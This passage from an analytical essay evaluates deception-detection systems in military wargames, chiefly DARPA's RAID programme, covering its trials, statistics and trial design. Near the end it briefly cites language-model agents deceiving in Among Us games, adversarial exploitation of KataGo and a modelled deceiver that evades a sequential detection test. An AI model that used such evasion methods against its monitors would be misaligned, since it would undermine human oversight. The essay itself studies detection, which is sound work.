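Whether a 30% chance of being right is good enough depends on the response. If responding to an alarm loses the defender 1 point and prevents all the damage from a feint, it is worthwhile whenever that damage would exceed about 3.4 points. Sending a drone for a second look may easily meet this condition, but refusing all further cooperation, as Alon and colleagues' receiver does, may not.

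The detector can also change the share of feints, because adversaries who learn that it catches most of them may try fewer. If the share fell to 1%, only about 7% of alarms would be correct, even though the detector would be working as well as before and deterring deception. An operator who judged it only by that percentage might switch it off, which would make feints worth trying again.

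## Wargame trials of systems built to detect deception

Between 2004 and 2008, DARPA's RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) built a complete system for detecting deception and tested it against experienced human opponents. The software had to estimate a live enemy's goals, positions, next moves and deceptions during a battle, fast enough for an infantry company commander to use the estimates.

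The battles took place in a simulated city. The Blue force, which RAID assisted, had 18 four-soldier teams and five armoured vehicles. The Red force, modelled on insurgents, had 20 teams of three. In a typical mission, Blue had to protect four buildings. Red could attack all of them or concentrate on one or two, and Blue had to work out which.

### RAID's two modules

As Ownby and Kott explain in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (2006), RAID's Adversarial Reasoning Module predicted what Red would do. One part inferred the goals and emotions of Red teams from their past behaviour, then simulated many possible futures. Another part treated the battle as a game. It took a goal, such as reaching a building, and generated sequences of moves that could achieve it, along with the enemy's countermoves and the replies to those. To save time, it searched groups of these sequences instead of individual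 moves.

The Deception Reasoning Module looked for feints, decoys and hidden units. According to *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005), it combined Blue's observations with the drawbacks of a deception for Red and the benefits if it worked.

Suppose Blue expects an attack in the south and sees three Red teams advancing openly in the north. If the advance is a feint, Red loses 3 points by weakening its real attack but gains 10 if Blue moves a platoon north in response. A feint is worthwhile for Red if it has more than a 30% chance of working, so Blue should take the possibility seriously. If Red had to commit ten teams and lose 12 points, a feint would always leave it worse off, so the advance would probably be genuine.

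This reasoning depends on knowing how Red values each outcome. RAID's developers began with experts' rules of thumb and planned to have the program learn the values later. A Red commander who cared less about losses than the experts assumed could accept such heavy losses in a feint that it looked like a real attack.

### Deception-robust estimation

One of RAID's techniques came from control theory. McEneaney and Singh (2007) tested it in *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, using a small game. Red has four tanks and can approach a valuable Blue site from either side. Blue has two armed drones, which need at least two time steps to switch from one route to the other. Red can hide tanks on one route and display decoys on the other. Blue loses 20 points if Red captures the site and 1 point for each Red unit that survives.

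The simplest approach is to plan for whichever situation is most likely given the observations. Red can easily exploit this. A more cautious approach also considers how much each situation would hurt Blue, and plans for the situation $i$ with the highest value of

$$\ln q_i + \kappa V_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the situation, $V_i$ is Blue's expected loss in it and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose Blue thinks there is an 80% chance that the main attack is on the right, where it would expect to lose 4 points, and a 20% chance that it is on the left, where it would expect to lose 10. Blue plans for the right when $\kappa = 0$ and switches to the left once $\kappa$ exceeds $\ln(4)/6 \approx 0.23$. With $\kappa = 1$, it would plan for the left unless an attack on the right was more than 400 times as likely.

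In McEneaney and Singh's simulations, this approach worked best with $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 0.6. With large values, Blue practically ignored its observations and did worse than when it planned for the most likely situation.

Deception-robust estimation did better than either approach. Blue considers the actions Red might have taken so far and works out what each would have led an ordinary Bayesian observer to believe. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across those beliefs. The number of possibilities can multiply at every step, which increases computing time. If Red has 10 options per step, there could be 100 million possibilities after eight steps. McEneaney and Singh therefore expected that larger problems might require the cautious approach. As in Hespanha and colleagues' air-strike model, Blue also has to know how well stealth and decoys work against its sensors.

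### The 2005 experiments

RAID's developers ran two experiments in 2005, each with nine valid pairs of games. Both games in a pair had the same mission, starting positions and Blue commander. The commander worked with RAID in one game and with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts in the other. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied.

Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics. The organisers did not tell them whether they faced RAID or the staff, and the players said afterwards that they had not known. Every 15 minutes, the organisers paused the battle and gave the commander new predictions and recommendations. The final score combined Blue's progress towards its objective with measures such as casualties on both sides.

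| | April 2005 | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which RAID scored higher | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average score with RAID | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Average score with the staff | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 10 |
| Reported statistical significance | 92.6% | 81% |

The reported significance levels mean that if RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would lead by at least this much about 7% of the time in the April experiment and 19% in the second. Treating the 18 pairs as a single sample gives an average lead of 3 points, and a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. RAID would win at least 11 of the 18 pairs by chance about 24% of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that RAID met the programme's stated goal of matching a human staff than that it was superior.

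The scores are also weak evidence of how well RAID inferred Red's intent. Blue commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so a high score could have come from a good plan that did not depend on predicting Red correctly.

RAID did better than the staff on more direct measures. On average, the staff's predictions of where Red teams would go had twice the error of RAID's. RAID was also 10–15 minutes faster at identifying demoralised or unenthusiastic teams. In one game, it labelled a team on Blue's flank cowardly. The commander left the flank unreinforced, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had assigned emotions to certain Red teams, and the players acted them out and recorded the actions that expressed them. The experiment did not test whether a determined team could feign cowardice to keep the flank open.

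### Nine feints

Both sides saw the location, strength and movement of every unit throughout the 2005 games. Red therefore could not hide a force or pass off a decoy as a real unit, so the games did not test RAID's ability to detect concealment. Red could still hide the purpose of a movement, as the adversary does in the earlier example of two guarded sites.

Red attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. With only nine feints, RAID's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Ownby and Kott don't explain how the feints were split between games with RAID and games with the staff, so even the observed rates of 44% and 33% are uncertain.

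A standard formula gives the number of feints needed to distinguish two detection rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 4/9 and 3/9, $n$ is about 300 feints each for RAID and the staff. The 2005 experiments produced nine feints in at least 36 games. At that rate, 600 feints would take about 2,400 games of two hours each.

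Testers could save time by showing RAID and the staff recordings of the same games. Each feint would then test both, and about 300 feints in total would be enough even if RAID's successes were unrelated to the staff's. But Red could not react to Blue in a recording, so the test would leave out deceptions that Red develops in response to Blue's actions.

### Hiding most of the enemy

In later experiments, Blue no longer had full information. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report that Blue typically knew of only 20–25% of the Red force at the start. It learned about the rest from observations that could be incomplete or wrong. Red used ambushes, civilian spies and concealment. Each experiment consisted of 20 to 30 games played over about two weeks.

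Kott and Milks measured accuracy by drawing a circle around each estimated Red position and enlarging all the circles until they contained half of Red's actual positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. Sixty percent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 metres or less, compared with 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's. About 34% of RAID's estimates were within 50 metres, compared with 10% of the staff's.

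RAID was therefore better at locating hidden forces by this measure, but the measure ignores the half of the enemy force that is hardest to find. If RAID located ten Red teams perfectly and missed ten others waiting in ambush, it would get a perfect score. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to contain 60% of the force could lead to significantly different conclusions.

A system's error depends partly on the skill of the Red commander, so a high or low error may reflect the commander rather than the system. Kott and Milks therefore compared RAID with a human staff. They argue that the gap between the software's error and the staff's stays roughly constant across deceivers, provided the two sets of estimates are similar. That condition would fail for deceptions that work only on people or only on machines. The comparison can also hide poor performance by both, so a trial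 should report the absolute errors as well.

In a later review of the programme, Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, found that more accurate estimates of Red's situation were associated with better battle scores. They attributed many of the staff's errors to fixation on patterns learned earlier. The staff discounted evidence against these patterns, which led to gross errors when Red innovated. More discussion among the staff was associated with less accurate estimates. Kott and colleagues suggest that discussion used up attention, although confusing battles could also have caused both the discussion and the errors.

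None of these results show how often RAID detected deception once Red could hide. Kott and Ownby's plan for the programme added stealthy movement in the second phase, and decoys and civilian diversions in the third, but Kott and Milks report only location errors. The programme's funding criteria, which Kott (2008) lists in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind*, covered the size of the problem, speed, workload, accuracy and Blue's overall score, with no separate target for detecting deceptions. Missing a deception could lower accuracy and Blue's score, but a system could still meet both targets by predicting ordinary movements well.

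### After the experiments

In August 2007, soldiers tried RAID in a live exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander used it in a vehicle, and battalion staff used it at a command post. RAID used reports of enemy sightings to estimate the locations of ambushes, roadside bombs and hidden positions. Kott, who managed the programme, describes the soldiers' feedback as encouraging but gives no accuracy figures for the exercise. At the time, the Army was planning to build parts of RAID into its main intelligence system.

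RAID's game-searching component, LG-RAID, remained in use after the programme ended. US military organisations had funded 18 projects involving it by 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, a draft article that a reviewer faulted for weak references. These projects used LG-RAID for planning and wargaming as well as for predicting enemy actions. They are evidence that the military found the software useful, but not that it could detect deception.

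### Newer wargames

RAID's central idea was that predicting an adversary's moves would help a commander make better decisions. Coady (2023), in *Providing predictions of adversary movements in a gridworld environment*, found support for this in a much simpler setting, where such predictions significantly improved the performance of human-machine teams. However, a team that trusts predictions may also suffer more when a deceiver makes them wrong.

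The US Army has since built a wargame for developing decision aids that can cope with deception. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, describe ARL Battlespace, in which friendly and hostile teams can include people and AI agents. The game leaves out most terrain detail so that researchers can concentrate on decisions, whereas RAID's simulator modelled individual doors and windows. The report outlines deception scenarios, including one with a honeypot. Its pilot experiment tested simple agents that learned from human play, an early step towards the kind of trial RAID conducted.

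Language models make it possible to run many more games. Mirakhor's Among Us study ran thousands of games and collected regular reports of the players' suspicions, so it avoids two problems with RAID's feint results, the small sample and the lack of detail about what the observer believed. But its deceivers were unskilled language models. The agents in Tracebit's experiments were attacking computer networks, so they did not have to interpret troop movements. RAID had far fewer games, but its opponents were skilled people trying to win a battle.

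### Designing a better trial

RAID's opponents could change tactics freely but did not know when they were facing a machine. This blinding made the comparison with the staff fair, but it also prevented the opponents from training against RAID to find its weaknesses, the approach that worked against KataGo. A sound evaluation would therefore need both a blind comparison and a separate set of games in which Red knows it faces the software, can practise against it and sees how it reacts.

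Knowing how the detector works can help a deceiver greatly. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, modelled an observer that checks for deception with a sequential test, which accumulates evidence over time. Their deceiver changes its path to corrupt the observer's data while limiting the evidence the test collects against it. In simulations, it misled the observer and remained undetected with a probability near 1.

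Testers also need a record of what the deceiver intended. In the 2005 experiments, the commanders gave the organisers an overview of their plans before each game. In a detailed log, Red would note when each feint began, what Blue was supposed to conclude from it and when Red's plan changed. Without such a log, a commander could later call a failed attack a feint, or turn a feint into a real attack when it met no resistance and leave no record of the change. Testers should record Blue's estimates and orders at the same moments, so they can tell whether Blue misjudged Red's intent or judged it correctly but responded badly.

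Counting false alarms requires games without deception. Ownby and Kott do not report false alarms for either RAID or the staff. If Red makes 100 notable moves per game and, as in 2005, attempts about one feint every four games, a detector that catches 44% of feints and wrongly flags 1% of other moves would be right in only 10% of its alarms. Red's players should not tell Blue which games are free of deception, since Blue might then stop looking for it.

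Finally, the trial needs many different deceivers as well as many feints. Feints by the same commander tend to resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. If each commander contributes $m$ feints and the correlation between their outcomes is $r$, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With ten feints per commander and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 feints needed per group increase by a factor of 1.9 to 570. This would require 57 commanders for RAID and 57 for the staff, or the same 57 playing against both. Language models could play Red cheaply enough to reach these numbers and could help find weaknesses, but a system that detects their feints might still miss those of an experienced officer.
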